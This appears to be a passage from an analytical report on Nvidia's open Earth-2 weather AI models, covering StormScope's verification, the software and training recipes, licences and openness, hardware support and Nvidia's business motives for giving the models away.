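An ensemble is reliable if its probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. When it gives a 70 per cent chance of a strong echo, one should appear about 70 per cent of the time. If an echo that strong appears only 40 per cent of the time, the ensemble is overconfident, and an airport that closes its ramp whenever the forecast chance passes 70 per cent will close it too often.

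In January, StormScope's 24-member ensemble gave probabilities that were somewhat too high for echoes above 20 and 30 dBZ. The revised system was more reliable than WoFS during the first two hours, at 40 and 55 dBZ. In the third hour, both ensembles had too little spread. This matters more here than in a global forecast, because by then a storm's exact position is no longer predictable and the probabilities are the most useful information left.

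### NowcastNet

WoFS is the best physics-based model to compare StormScope with, but methods that start from the radar image are a better comparison for the first hour, when they do well. NowcastNet, which Yuchen Zhang and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, is one of the strongest AI models of this kind and uses only radar. One part of it learns how rain moves and how it grows or decays, and a generative network then adds the fine detail missing from this first forecast. In January, Pathak and colleagues named NowcastNet as one of the benchmarks they had not yet compared StormScope with.

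The revised paper compares StormScope with NowcastNet, which is slightly better on some of the scores. StormScope's advantage is clearest in its probabilities. The researchers tested both models' probabilities at three levels: the 90th percentile, which only the strongest tenth of values exceed, the 97.5th and the 99.9th. NowcastNet was "dramatically overconfident" at every level and every lead time up to three hours, and its ensemble members were too alike. StormScope's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies throughout.

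A user who wants a single good forecast of the next hour may therefore gain little by switching from NowcastNet to StormScope, but someone who has to decide whether a 30 per cent risk justifies stopping a concert will gain more. StormScope also predicts satellite images and lightning, which NowcastNet does not.

### Forecasters' ratings in 2026

Scores at grid points don't show whether a forecast would help a forecaster on duty. NOAA tests this every spring in its Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma. According to OpenSnow's *StormNet ranks first outperforming Google and other models*, NSSL and the Storm Prediction Center run the tests from late April through May, at the height of the storm season, and hundreds of meteorologists take part. Many of the models that NOAA uses today, including HRRR, were tested there.

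In 2026, forecasters gave StormScope a median rating of 8 out of 10 across 111 evaluations, according to Pathak and colleagues. It was compared with an AI emulator of WoFS, a network trained to reproduce that physics-based system's forecasts.

NSSL's emulator, WoFSCast, is an adaptation of GraphCast, Google's global model (Potvin, Flora and colleagues, *WoFSCast*). ERA5 provides a long, consistent record of larger weather systems, but no comparable record resolves individual thunderstorms, so the developers trained WoFSCast on output from WoFS itself. According to NSSL, WoFSCast predicts storms up to two hours ahead in less than a minute. StormScope takes several times as long, but it covers the whole country, while WoFSCast covers only a region.

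Comparing StormScope with an emulator, WoFSCast, makes it harder to judge how it would rate against the physics system, WoFS. NSSL's web summary of its year, *2025 In a Flash*, reports that WoFSCast and WoFS received similar accuracy ratings in the 2025 testbed, so a model that does well against one would probably do well against the other. But NSSL has kept developing WoFSCast since then. An emulator also inherits the weaknesses of the model it learned from, including storms that start in the wrong place, so StormScope should have much the same early advantage over WoFSCast as over WoFS.

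A median of 8 is still encouraging, because the ratings came from professional storm forecasters who saw the model's output during a real season. But the median doesn't show how bad the worst forecasts were. Several forecasters will often have rated the same storms, so the 111 ratings are not independent. Ratings by eye may also favour models that produce realistic images, which diffusion models do very well.

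StormScope was one of many AI systems at the testbed. OpenSnow, an American forecasting company, reports that its StormNet came first in a different part of the experiment, on forecasts of severe hazards. NOAA is working on WoFSCast and HRRRCast, and the programme for its August workshop lists new results for each, along with a talk on all the AI results from the spring (NOAA, 2026).

### Three hours, not six

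Nvidia describes StormScope as covering zero to six hours. After three hours, the revised system has almost no advantage over WoFS, and it does worse on the strongest echoes. The only evidence for hours four to six is the January test of the hourly version, which was no longer clearly ahead of HRRR at that range, so a forecaster planning at midday for the evening still needs a physics model.

The choice of test days also limits what the scores mean. All 929 forecasts come from occasions when NOAA was running WoFS because it expected severe weather, so the scores don't measure how often StormScope predicts storms that never form on an ordinary summer afternoon, or how well it predicts a line of winter showers. The false alarms matter most, because on a day with many storms a wrongly placed echo often lands near a real one and counts as a hit within the 33 km neighbourhood. On a quiet day there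 would be nothing nearby to match it. The January test did cover the whole year, but it compared StormScope with weaker forecasts and used lower thresholds.

Another limitation is that StormScope predicts radar echoes but not hail size or wind gusts. In the United States, a thunderstorm is officially severe if it produces hail at least an inch (2.5 cm) across, gusts of at least 58 miles per hour (93 km/h) or a tornado. Radar echoes are only loosely related to hail size and gusts. Very heavy rain and moderate hail can produce the same reflectivity, and a collapsing storm can produce its strongest gusts while its echo is weakening. WoFS calculates the wind throughout the storm, so it can indicate rotation and strong gusts directly. A forecaster could sensibly use StormScope to see where a storm will be in an hour and WoFS to judge how dangerous it will be. The published scores give no evidence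 that StormScope could replace WoFS.

### Agencies and companies trying it

When Nvidia announced StormScope, it named three organizations that were evaluating it. The National Weather Service was considering the new Earth-2 models for its operational workflows. The Weather Company, a large American commercial forecaster, was evaluating StormScope for local severe weather, and the French energy company TotalEnergies was evaluating it for short-term risks to its energy systems. The Israel Meteorological Service, which already runs CorrDiff, said it planned to add StormScope.

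Emmanuel Le Borgne, who manages weather forecast products at TotalEnergies, called models like StormScope "groundbreaking for our business" because minutes and local effects matter so much in energy systems. Le Borgne spoke on launch day, while the evaluation was still under way, and gave no figures for accuracy or money saved.

The Weather Company does not seem to have published any results since. Pathak and colleagues thank three of its scientists for advice on the January paper, including Montgomery Flora, who had led the development of WoFSCast. Flora's involvement makes it more likely that the researchers chose sensible tests for storms, but an evaluation by the company would be less convincing than one by a forecaster with no connection to the project.

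The testbed is the closest thing to a public verdict from the National Weather Service, whose Storm Prediction Center helps run it. Good ratings there are usually an early step toward daily use, but the process can be slow. WoFS's developers set out their plans in 2009 as "a vision for 2020", and the system reached the service for demonstration in 2025.

There is little evidence of how accurate StormScope is outside the United States. Earthmover's *NVIDIA* describes how the data company Earthmover and Nvidia built a service that turns Meteosat images into a two-hour forecast with the European version of StormScope. The service shows that the model can run on live data with little delay, but not how accurate its forecasts are. The scores against WoFS don't measure this accuracy either, because they are for radar echoes, which the European version doesn't predict.

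## Software, training recipes and licences

People outside Nvidia can run the Earth-2 models with Earth2Studio and train their own versions with PhysicsNeMo. Both are free Python libraries under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notices.

### Running a forecast with Earth2Studio

To make a forecast with a trained network, a user has to download a weather analysis, select the right variables, and convert them to the units, order and grid that the network needs. In *Earth2Studio*, Robinson (2026) calls turning a published network into a complete forecasting system a "key bottleneck".

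Earth2Studio does the conversion with interchangeable parts, so the user can choose a data source, a model, a way of varying the starting state and a place to save the output. The example in Nvidia's *Running Ensemble Inference* uses the first FourCastNet. The software downloads 26 variables from NOAA's GFS analysis for 1 January 2024, adds different random noise to each of eight ensemble members, and runs the network for ten steps to forecast 60 hours ahead. It saves only the temperature at two metres and the total water vapour, in Zarr format, which lets users open one map without loading the whole file. The eight forecasts took about 40 seconds on a GPU.

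Using random noise alone is a good way to learn the software, but it gives too little spread for a good ensemble. Earth2Studio also includes bred vectors, the method used in HENS. Nvidia's example *Ensemble Forecasting with Downscaling* combines bred vectors with one of the HENS networks and passes each global forecast to the Taiwan version of CorrDiff, so one program turns a global analysis into local maps.

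Switching models in Nvidia's *Earth2Studio* (2024) usually means changing a line or two. Its collection includes ECMWF's AIFS and several Google models. It also offers instructions that let AI coding agents install the software and write a first forecast script. Results from the quick-start example for FourCastNet 3 may not match the published accuracy, because the example starts from GFS, while the published scores come from forecasts that started from ERA5.

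### Training with PhysicsNeMo

PhysicsNeMo contains network designs, tools for loading data, and code that divides training across many GPUs. It also has recipes, which are folders containing a training program and its settings for a particular model. The smallest is meant for learning. With its default settings, Nvidia's *Unified Recipe for Training Global Weather Forecasting Models* downloads a tiny dataset and runs on a GPU with 8 GB of memory, about as much as a gaming PC has.

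Nvidia's *Weather and Climate Examples* lists recipes for GraphCast, the first FourCastNet, CorrDiff and regional diffusion models, among others. Most require the user to prepare the data. For the regional model StormCast, for example, the user must supply a combined set of HRRR and ERA5 maps, or a custom data loader for another pair of models, according to Nvidia's *StormCast*.

The recipe for HealDA would let a weather agency add its own observations. A programmer writes a loader that returns a table of readings for each requested time, and the rest of the pipeline stays mostly the same. The agency still has to retrain the network before it can use a new type of instrument. Nvidia marks the recipe as "under active construction", so the code may change.

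### Adapting CorrDiff to one country

A national weather service that wants 2.5 km forecasts and already runs a regional physics model at that resolution would probably find CorrDiff the easiest Nvidia model to adapt, because Nvidia's *Generative Correction Diffusion Model (CorrDiff) for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* gives full instructions for setting it up in a new region.

The service must supply pairs of maps, a coarse one from a global model and a detailed one from its own model, and both must show the same weather at the same hour. Nvidia recommends at least 50,000 pairs, or nearly six years of hourly maps, but this isn't a strict minimum, since the original Taiwan model had only about 24,000. A service that trains the diffusion model on small patches of the map may count every patch as a sample, but patches from the same hour are similar, so they add less than the same number of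 patches from different hours.

Storage is a minor obstacle. A region 1,000 km across has 400 × 400 points at this resolution, so a map of ten variables takes about 6.4 MB and 50,000 maps take 320 GB. Producing the maps is much harder for a service that has no archive. At the speed the physics model WRF reached in the Taiwan study, simulating 50,000 hours would occupy 928 processor cores for about 53 days.

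According to Nvidia, CorrDiff can reliably refine the grid up to 16-fold if the output has the same variables as the input, and up to 11-fold if it must also infer new ones. For a 28 km global model, these limits correspond to grids of about 1.8 km and 2.5 km. The Taiwan model slightly exceeded the 11-fold limit, with a 12.5-fold refinement and radar reflectivity as a new variable.

The service's programmers then write short code that returns the two maps for any given hour, with the coarse map already interpolated to the fine grid. They can include the lead time, which helps if the coarse maps are forecasts rather than analyses. Nvidia suggests debugging with a small version of the network first. Its practice version, CorrDiff-Mini, trains in around 10 hours on A100 GPUs, and Nvidia warns against using its output for real applications.

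Training starts with the U-Net, which predicts the average detailed map. In its guide to downscaling climate projections, Nvidia recommends running the trained U-Net on data kept out of training and measuring the typical size of its errors for each variable. These error sizes set the scale for the diffusion model, so that a variable with large errors doesn't dominate the training.

If the region is too large to process at once, the service has to choose a patch size. Let $r(s)$ be the U-Net's error at place $s$. The correlation between errors a distance $d$ apart is

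$$\rho(d) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(s),\, r(s+d)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

The patch should be at least as wide as the distance at which $\rho$ falls to about zero. If errors 100 km apart are unrelated, a patch on a 2.5 km grid needs at least 40 points along each side. A smaller patch would contain only part of a typical rain band, so the network couldn't learn the band's full structure.

CorrDiff usually has to be trained from scratch for a new region, although starting from a network that Nvidia has already trained would save computing. Nvidia advises training from scratch unless the new region lies within the old one and the two share enough variables. (The instructions give the second condition as "at most half" of the variables, presumably a mistake for "at least half".) A service outside the United States therefore can't build on the US version. The published networks may not load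 in the current training program, and Nvidia recommends them mainly for running forecasts.

#### Hardware

A single GPU is enough if the network fits in its memory, but training can be very slow. Nvidia's original US version took about 5,000 GPU-hours on A100s, which is a little over three days on 64 GPUs or about seven months on one. Nvidia has since improved the code and says the US version now takes under 1,000 GPU-hours and a version for most countries around 100. A 100-hour run would take about four days on one GPU, or overnight on a server with eight. A service could rent this much computing for one training run, so the archive is likely to cost more than the GPUs.

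#### Checks before use

Nvidia supplies a program that scores the finished model on data not used in training. The service should set aside whole years for this, because maps from neighbouring hours are so similar that a random selection would test the model on weather almost identical to its training data.

A simple baseline is also important. In the climate guide, Nvidia compared CorrDiff with plain interpolation of a climate model's output for 2010. CorrDiff reduced the average error in daily temperature from 2.06 to 0.99 °C and the errors in both wind components from 1.55 to 0.87 m/s. But it increased the average bias in the north–south wind from almost nothing to 0.2 m/s, which the error figures alone don't show.

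The guide also treats a CRPS below the average error of a single prediction as evidence that the ensemble's spread is meaningful. As in the Taiwan study, this test is too easy. Earth2Studio can produce a stricter one, the rank histogram, by counting how many ensemble members were lower than each observation. With nine members the count has ten possible values, and in a reliable ensemble each should occur about 10 per cent of the time. If a quarter of the observations fall below all nine members and another quarter above them, the ensemble is far too narrow.

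These checks don't show whether CorrDiff improves on what the service already has. To find out, the service would have to run CorrDiff alongside its regional model for at least one rainy season and score both against weather stations. MeteoSwiss's version became competitive only after substantial changes, so the standard recipe may not be enough in the mountains.

#### What stays difficult

The network depends on the global model that supplies its coarse input maps. When ECMWF upgrades its physics model, as it did in May 2026, the typical errors in those maps can change, and the service has to check whether it needs to retrain the network. The service also has to fetch new forecasts on time every day, handle missing data, and keep a fallback in case of failure.

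Keeping up with Earth2Studio also takes work, because new versions sometimes break older programs. The software was at version 0.19 in October 2026. Version 0.10 dropped support for Python 3.10, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Earth2Studio*. One Nvidia developer has made more than half of the project's 761 code changes, so a service that uses Earth2Studio depends on Nvidia continuing to fund it. But the Apache licence allows others to take over the code if Nvidia stops.

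Companies with money and staff can manage all this, but a small weather service might have only a few people to do it. Nvidia reports that for G42's 2 km model of the United Arab Emirates, one of the group's companies, Space42, produced the training data and another, Inception, trained the network.

### What is public for each model

Nvidia's announcement called Earth-2 "the world's first fully open, accelerated weather AI software stack", and in its post for developers the company described it as "completely open". How open a model is depends on what its developer has published. The weights, the numbers that training produces, are enough to run a model, but reproducing or retraining it also requires the training code and the data.

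| Model | Weights | Code to run it | Code to train it | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Two of three versions | Yes | No recipe listed | ERA5, public |
| StormScope | Yes | Yes | Only a general recipe for regional diffusion models | Satellite and radar images from public agencies |
| HealDA | Since March 2026 | Yes | Yes, unfinished | ERA5 and NOAA's observation archive, both public |
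| CorrDiff | Several regions | Yes | Yes | Taiwan data for non-commercial use, and a small US set |
| FourCastNet 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate library, Makani | ERA5, public |

The main gap is training code for two of the three new models, Atlas and StormScope. Earth2Studio's page refers users to PhysicsNeMo for training recipes, but the list there includes neither model. An experienced team could write its own training code from the published network and the description in the Atlas paper. A recipe would be especially useful for fine-tuning Atlas on operational analyses, probably the change a weather agency would most want to make.

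Most of the training data are public only in raw form, so anyone who wants to repeat the training has to download the originals and process them again. According to the model cards, Nvidia used 16 TB of ERA5 data for Atlas and 25 TB of processed images for the Meteosat version of StormScope. HealDA's observations are easier to get than most. NOAA's *Introducing GEFSv13 Replay Dataset Designed for Training of AI Models* describes an archive on Amazon's and Google's clouds that users can download without a transfer fee.

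The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system. Atlas does not meet the code requirement, so "open weights" describes it better than Nvidia's term "open-source models".

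### The licences

Atlas and HealDA are under the NVIDIA Open Model License. It allows users to run, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially, without paying Nvidia, which claims no ownership of the output. The permission ends if the user removes a safety guardrail without replacing it, or files a copyright or patent infringement suit over the model. The guardrail condition has little practical effect here because weather models don't have guardrails like those in chatbots. Under the 2025 text, Nvidia can also update the terms for legal or regulatory reasons, and users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. A weather service planning to use Atlas for ten years may want legal advice on this clause.

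Nvidia licensed the Meteosat version of StormScope under OpenMDW 1.1, a licence from the Linux Foundation. OpenMDW covers weights, code, data and documentation together, whereas it is unclear how ordinary software licences apply to weights. It does not restrict how people use the model, but anyone who passes the model on must include the licence and existing notices. Users who sue over the model lose their licence.

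Nvidia doesn't seem to have moved the older models to the new licence. Nvidia's HealDA card lists the NVIDIA Open Model License, and so does a copy of the Atlas card from September 2026, two months after the Meteosat release.

Anyone who combines several models in a forecasting system has to comply with every licence involved. Earth2Studio's Apache licence covers only the library, and Nvidia warns users to check that they have the rights to each model and dataset they load through it. The Taiwan dataset has the strictest terms, a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use and the sharing of adapted versions. It is legally unsettled whether a network trained on such data counts as an adaptation.

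### What others had already opened

Before January 2026, ECMWF had the strongest claim to openness. It had published the weights of AIFS and its ensemble version, with the training settings, under a licence that allows commercial use. It had also worked with several national weather services to develop Anemoi, a set of open libraries for preparing data, training models and running forecasts. Norway's weather service had used Anemoi to train a global model with extra detail over the Nordic region. ECMWF's releases gave outsiders more of what they need to retrain a global forecasting model than Nvidia provides for Atlas.

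Other groups have built on these tools. aifs-modal's *how it works* describes a program that runs AIFS, or users' own fine-tuned versions of it, on rented cloud computers. *Create Training Data*, from NOAA's EAGLE project, explains how to turn archives such as GFS, HRRR and ERA5 into training data for Anemoi.

Microsoft had published Aurora's code and weights, with instructions for fine-tuning. Google had published GenCast in December 2024, but the licence for the weights excluded commercial use. When Atlas came out, anyone who wanted to sell forecasts from an open diffusion model therefore had more freedom with it than with GenCast.

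In August 2026, Google DeepMind released the code and weights of its cyclone models, WeatherNext 2 and a smaller version, WeatherNext 2-mini, which runs in a free online notebook. Google's *Release notes* mention only the mini version for August, but the model page also lists the full quarter-degree version, and Nvidia had added it to Earth2Studio by October. Google now licenses the code under Apache 2.0 and everything else in the collection, which includes GenCast, under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. Google describes the release as model code, weights and demonstration notebooks, so it resembles Nvidia's release of Atlas more than ECMWF's release of AIFS.

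In November, Google DeepMind's *PARDIG &amp; SatWeave* (2026) introduced two open datasets covering several decades. PARDIG gives worldwide precipitation on a 10 km grid every 15 minutes, and SatWeave merges images from five geostationary satellites every hour, according to the page for *WeatherNext 3*. Google updates both in near-real time. Other developers can use them to avoid much of the data preparation that Nvidia leaves to its users, and the precipitation maps would be especially useful where there is no radar. SatWeave's hourly images are too infrequent to train a StormScope with ten-minute steps, but they might be enough for an hourly version. Google provides WeatherNext 3 forecasts through its products and cloud services but does not offer the model for download.

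### In what sense Nvidia was first

Nvidia's claim is strongest on the range of tasks its models cover. AIFS, Aurora and GenCast are global forecasting models, and none of these releases included data assimilation or storm nowcasting. Nvidia put open models for both tasks in one collection with models for global forecasting and downscaling, and provided a common library for all of them.

The collection lacked data assimilation until HealDA's weights became available in March. HealDA's training code was not ready at the launch either. On 28 January, two days after the announcement, the GitHub user aayushg55 proposed adding the code to PhysicsNeMo in a draft proposal, *HealDA Integration* (2026).

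"Fully open" is harder to defend if it means that outsiders can rebuild every model, because the training recipes for Atlas and StormScope are missing. "Accelerated" adds little to the claim, because it means that the software runs on GPUs or similar chips, as AIFS, Aurora and GenCast also do. A fair version of the claim would be that, from March 2026, Nvidia had the first collection from a single developer with downloadable AI models for every main stage of forecasting.

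### Running the models without Nvidia chips

All the model cards describe the models as "designed and/or optimized" for Nvidia's GPUs. The cards for Atlas, HealDA and the Meteosat StormScope list three generations of supported chips, Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell, which Nvidia introduced between 2020 and 2024. The US version of CorrDiff also supports the older Turing generation, but its card doesn't mention Blackwell. The lists include no chips from other makers.

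These statements describe what Nvidia supports, but the models can run at least in part on other hardware. They use PyTorch, a general AI library that also works on ordinary processors and AMD's GPUs. In the HealDA documentation, Nvidia specifies a different output format for runs on an ordinary processor, so the developers evidently allowed for such runs. The sample program in the climate guide also switches to the processor if it doesn't find an Nvidia GPU.

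Whether running on a server processor is practical depends on the model. If the processor is 50 times slower than the GPUs in Nvidia's tests, HealDA's network would take 3.5 seconds instead of 0.07, which hardly matters for an analysis needed a few times a day. A 15-day forecast would take nearly three hours with the CRPS version of Atlas and more than three days with the interpolant version. StormScope tolerates the least slowdown. Its January version needs 33 seconds on an H100 for each ten-minute step of one branch, so on a processor more than 18 times slower it would run slower than real time.

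AMD GPUs could be fast enough, but a user would have to test them. Atlas's decoder and StormScope use local attention, which needs specially written code to run efficiently, and that code often works on only one maker's chips. Training depends more on Nvidia. The HealDA recipe, for instance, loads its data through CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, so an agency with other chips would have to adapt the recipe first.

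## Why Nvidia gives the models away

Nvidia charges nothing for Atlas, StormScope or HealDA, even for commercial use, because it earns its money from hardware. In the three months to 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres.

### How a free model can raise profits on chips

GPUs and weather models are complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who has the other. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of both, and the company selling the other can charge more.

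Suppose a forecasting system consists of hardware at price $h$ and a model at price $m$, both in thousands of dollars, and that $100 - h - m$ customers are willing to buy it. If the hardware costs 20 to make, the chip company's profit is

$$(h-20)(100-h-m)$$

which is highest when $h = (120-m)/2$. If another company charges 40 for the model, the chip company does best with a price of 40. It sells 20 systems and makes $400,000. If the model is free, the best hardware price rises to 60, sales double to 40 systems, and the profit quadruples to $1.6 million. The chip company would come out ahead even if it had to spend $1 million on developing the free model itself.

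Giving models away only works as a business strategy if they would otherwise cost a lot and customers then buy Nvidia's chips. Neither is certain. ECMWF and Microsoft had already released free global models before Atlas, so Atlas hardly changed the price of a global forecast. HealDA and StormScope had fewer free competitors. Forecasters can also use other chips; GenCast, for example, runs on Google's.

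Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, applies the argument to Nvidia's whole business in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Ellerbroek estimates that seven companies provide about 70 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and some of them are developing competing chips. More competition among models and cloud services would lower their prices, bring in other customers and leave chipmakers more of the profit. This is an investor's reading of Nvidia's strategy, and Ellerbroek was not discussing weather.

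### Nvidia's stated reasons

Nvidia's own explanations emphasize access, science and national control. In its January announcement, Nvidia said that cheaper AI forecasts would allow "more nations, weather enterprises and businesses" to run systems suited to their needs. Jensen Huang (2026) makes the same case for open models in general in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, saying that they let companies, universities and public institutions use advanced AI "without training every model from scratch". Training FourCastNet 3, for example, took about 90,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $270,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, and a weather service would also have needed researchers to design the model.

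Some evidence supports the scientific argument. Because FourCastNet 3 is open, researchers outside Nvidia could test it on cyclones and coastal wind, and Wang and colleagues could find out why its long runs fail. Outsiders can score the forecasts of a closed model such as WeatherNext 3, but they can't inspect the model to find out why a forecast went wrong.

National control is the most distinctive selling point. On its Earth-2 product page, Nvidia offers tools for "building sovereign AI weather systems". A government that has downloaded the weights can keep making forecasts if a foreign company raises its prices or withdraws its service. It can also train a model on data it doesn't want to share, and choose which regions and hazards get the most computing.

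But this control covers only part of the process. A country running Atlas still needs an analysis. It must get one from ECMWF or NOAA, or make one with HealDA from observations that come largely from other countries' satellites. It also needs chips, and the US government restricts where Nvidia can sell its best ones. Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* that Nvidia was urging customers to "own your own intelligence" just after the United States tightened those restrictions.

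The theory that Nvidia releases weather models to sell chips does not fit China well. Nvidia says the Chinese energy company GCL uses Earth-2 models in its operational solar power forecasts and finds them cheaper and more accurate than physics-based forecasts. Yet Nvidia's revenue forecast for the current quarter includes no sales of data-centre computing to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. GCL may be using chips it already had, and Nvidia may hope to sell in China again. For now, though, an open release helps Chinese users without bringing Nvidia much business there.

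Nvidia also adapts its message to its audience. In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) presented the company's open models as something Europeans could run on infrastructure they control. In December, Nvidia introduced a new set of models, which it described as advancing "U.S. technology leadership". A European government might see a conflict between these messages, though there is none for a company that sells chips on both continents.

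### Nemotron, Cosmos and the other open families

Earth-2 is a small part of Nvidia's open-model programme. Huang says Nvidia has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face. In the January announcement, Nvidia compares Earth-2 with five other families: Nemotron for AI agents, Cosmos for simulating the physical world, Isaac GR00T for humanoid robots, Alpamayo for self-driving cars, and Clara for biomedicine.

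The link to hardware is clearest with Alpamayo. Briski describes the latest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, as optimized for DRIVE AGX Thor, Nvidia's computer for vehicles. A carmaker that adopts both needs one of these computers in every car. Nemotron can also create demand that grows with use, because each task a company's AI agents perform requires computing. SAP, Salesforce and Shopify are among the companies working with Nemotron models and data.

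Weather is different because one forecast can serve everybody. Once a national service has calculated tomorrow's temperatures, it needs no more GPUs to send them to ten million phones than to ten. More users therefore don't require more chips, unless they want forecasts of their own.

### The Hugging Face purchase

Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, the site where it publishes most of these models. Huang announced on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders in cash and up to $1 billion to employees as shares to keep them at the company, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B* (2026). Axios, Fortune and Deutsche Welle (Taha, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, 2026) also reported the deal.

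Nvidia had not completed the purchase by 4 December. It still needs regulators' approval and expects to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Huang had left as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said these leadership changes had not derailed the plan.

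The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concludes in Fortune that Nvidia is paying for the site's central position in open AI rather than for its present business. Nvidia can easily afford the price, which equals about 11 days of its data-centre revenue.

In 2025 Hugging Face turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). Delangue now argues that the sale to Nvidia will help spread AI around the world and avoid "too much concentration of power", which is surprising given that Nvidia is the largest chipmaker. Analysts quoted in Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* disagreed about whether the sale would benefit open AI. Some welcomed the extra money and support, while others worried about the companies' different cultures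 or couldn't see how Nvidia would make a business out of other developers' models.

Huang has promised that the site will stay open to every model developer and will not require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because developers could leave if the site favoured its owner. But even a neutral site would give Nvidia an advantage. Naveen Chhabra of the research firm Forrester told Axios that Nvidia would learn which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the public did.

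The immediate effect on a weather service is small. The licences allow it to keep and pass on copies of the Earth-2 models, so it doesn't depend on Hugging Face once it has downloaded them. It would still need the site for new versions and for other developers' models. Separately, Nvidia warns in its filing on the purchase that governments could restrict open models.

### How many chips weather forecasting needs

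The published running times allow a rough estimate of how many GPUs a national weather service would need. Suppose the service wants to run a 56-member Atlas ensemble in about an hour and a half and a 24-member StormScope ensemble in five and a half minutes, and also wants enough GPUs to retrain a model the size of Atlas.

| Task | GPUs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HealDA analysis | 1 | Less than a second per analysis |
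| Atlas, interpolant version | 56 | One GPU per member for 94 minutes |
| StormScope | 48 | Two GPUs per member |
| Training | 32 | The number Nvidia used for Atlas |
| Total | 137 | |

If each GPU costs $40,000 including its share of the server (an assumption, since prices vary), the system costs about $5.5 million. If 190 countries each bought one, they would spend about $1.04 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much in 21 hours:

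$$\frac{\$1.04\ \text{billion}}{\$107.6\ \text{billion}/91\ \text{days}} \approx 0.88\ \text{days}$$

If the services replaced their systems every five years, they would provide about one dollar in every 2,000 of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its current rate. This estimate is high because the StormScope timing is for the whole United States, while most countries are far smaller and many have no radar network. The Atlas timing is also for an older chip, the A100 from 2020.

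Better models could also reduce the number of chips forecasters need. With the CRPS version of Atlas, two GPUs could produce 56 ensemble members in the time the interpolant version takes to produce them on 56 GPUs. Nvidia would sell fewer chips unless forecasters ran about 28 times as many forecasts.

### Larger ensembles and finer grids

Forecasters may well want larger ensembles. Running as many members as HENS, 7,424, on the interpolant version of Atlas would take 7,424 GPUs to finish in 94 minutes. That hardware would cost one forecasting centre about $300 million, though an insurer that needed so many members would probably choose a faster model.

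A finer grid would need even more computing. A global model at 2.8 km would have 100 times as many points as Atlas. If computing grew in proportion, a 56-member ensemble would need 5,600 GPUs, or 33,600 if it also forecast every hour instead of every six hours. The larger system would cost about $1.3 billion, which few weather agencies could afford. Even if twelve centres each bought one and replaced it every five years, Nvidia would earn $3.2 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue.

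These sums are too small relative to Nvidia's revenue for weather to matter much to the company's growth, but a project only has to cover its own costs. If Earth-2 employs 50 people at $500,000 each, its staff cost $25 million a year. At Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8 per cent, a $40,000 GPU leaves about $30,000 to cover other costs. Nvidia could therefore pay for the staff by selling about 840 extra GPUs a year, equivalent to about six of the national systems in the table. Only GPUs that customers would not have bought without Earth-2 count, which excludes any that a weather service would have bought anyway to run ECMWF's AIFS.

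Many of those extra chips would replace other companies' processors. The physics models in Nvidia's speed comparisons ran on AMD and Fujitsu hardware, so Nvidia can gain from the switch to AI even if weather services spend less on computing overall. In an extreme example from data assimilation, MITRE, one of the organizations behind HealDA, uses another Nvidia method to make a detailed weather map of the United States. Conventional methods need millions of processor-hours a year for such maps, while this one needs an hour on a single GPU, according to heise online's *Nvidia releases three open-source AI models for weather forecasting*. Nvidia makes very little from an hour of GPU time, but still more than it made from other companies' processors.

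### National AI centres

Nvidia may have more to gain from national computing centres that run many kinds of AI. Weather forecasting would use a small share of such a centre's capacity, but it is a public service that a government can cite when it asks for funding. The same machines can also run Nvidia's other open models.

Nvidia's sales to data-centre customers other than the largest cloud companies were $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, secwatch.observer reports. These customers include smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. If Earth-2 led to 0.1% of those sales, it would bring in $47.5 million a quarter, about as much as the 190 national weather systems in the earlier estimate. No published figure shows whether Earth-2 leads to that many sales.

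Nvidia's announcement also doesn't report any purchase of chips for Earth-2. It names the Israel Meteorological Service, Taiwan's Central Weather Administration and the US National Weather Service as users or evaluators, but all three could be using GPUs they already own or rent. The argument that Earth-2 sells hardware therefore rests on economic reasoning rather than a documented sale. A purchase would be fairly easy to spot in public records, because government agencies usually have to publish large contracts. To support the argument, the contract would also need to show that the agency chose Nvidia's chips because of Earth-2.

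### Dependence on one supplier

Free software can influence later sales even if it doesn't produce one immediately. A meteorologist who learns to train models with PhysicsNeMo will probably use it again in the next job, and code written for Nvidia's chips is a reason to keep buying them. TechRepublic's *Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* makes this point about AI in general. Closely integrated chips and software are easier to set up and can run faster, but they make it harder to change supplier.

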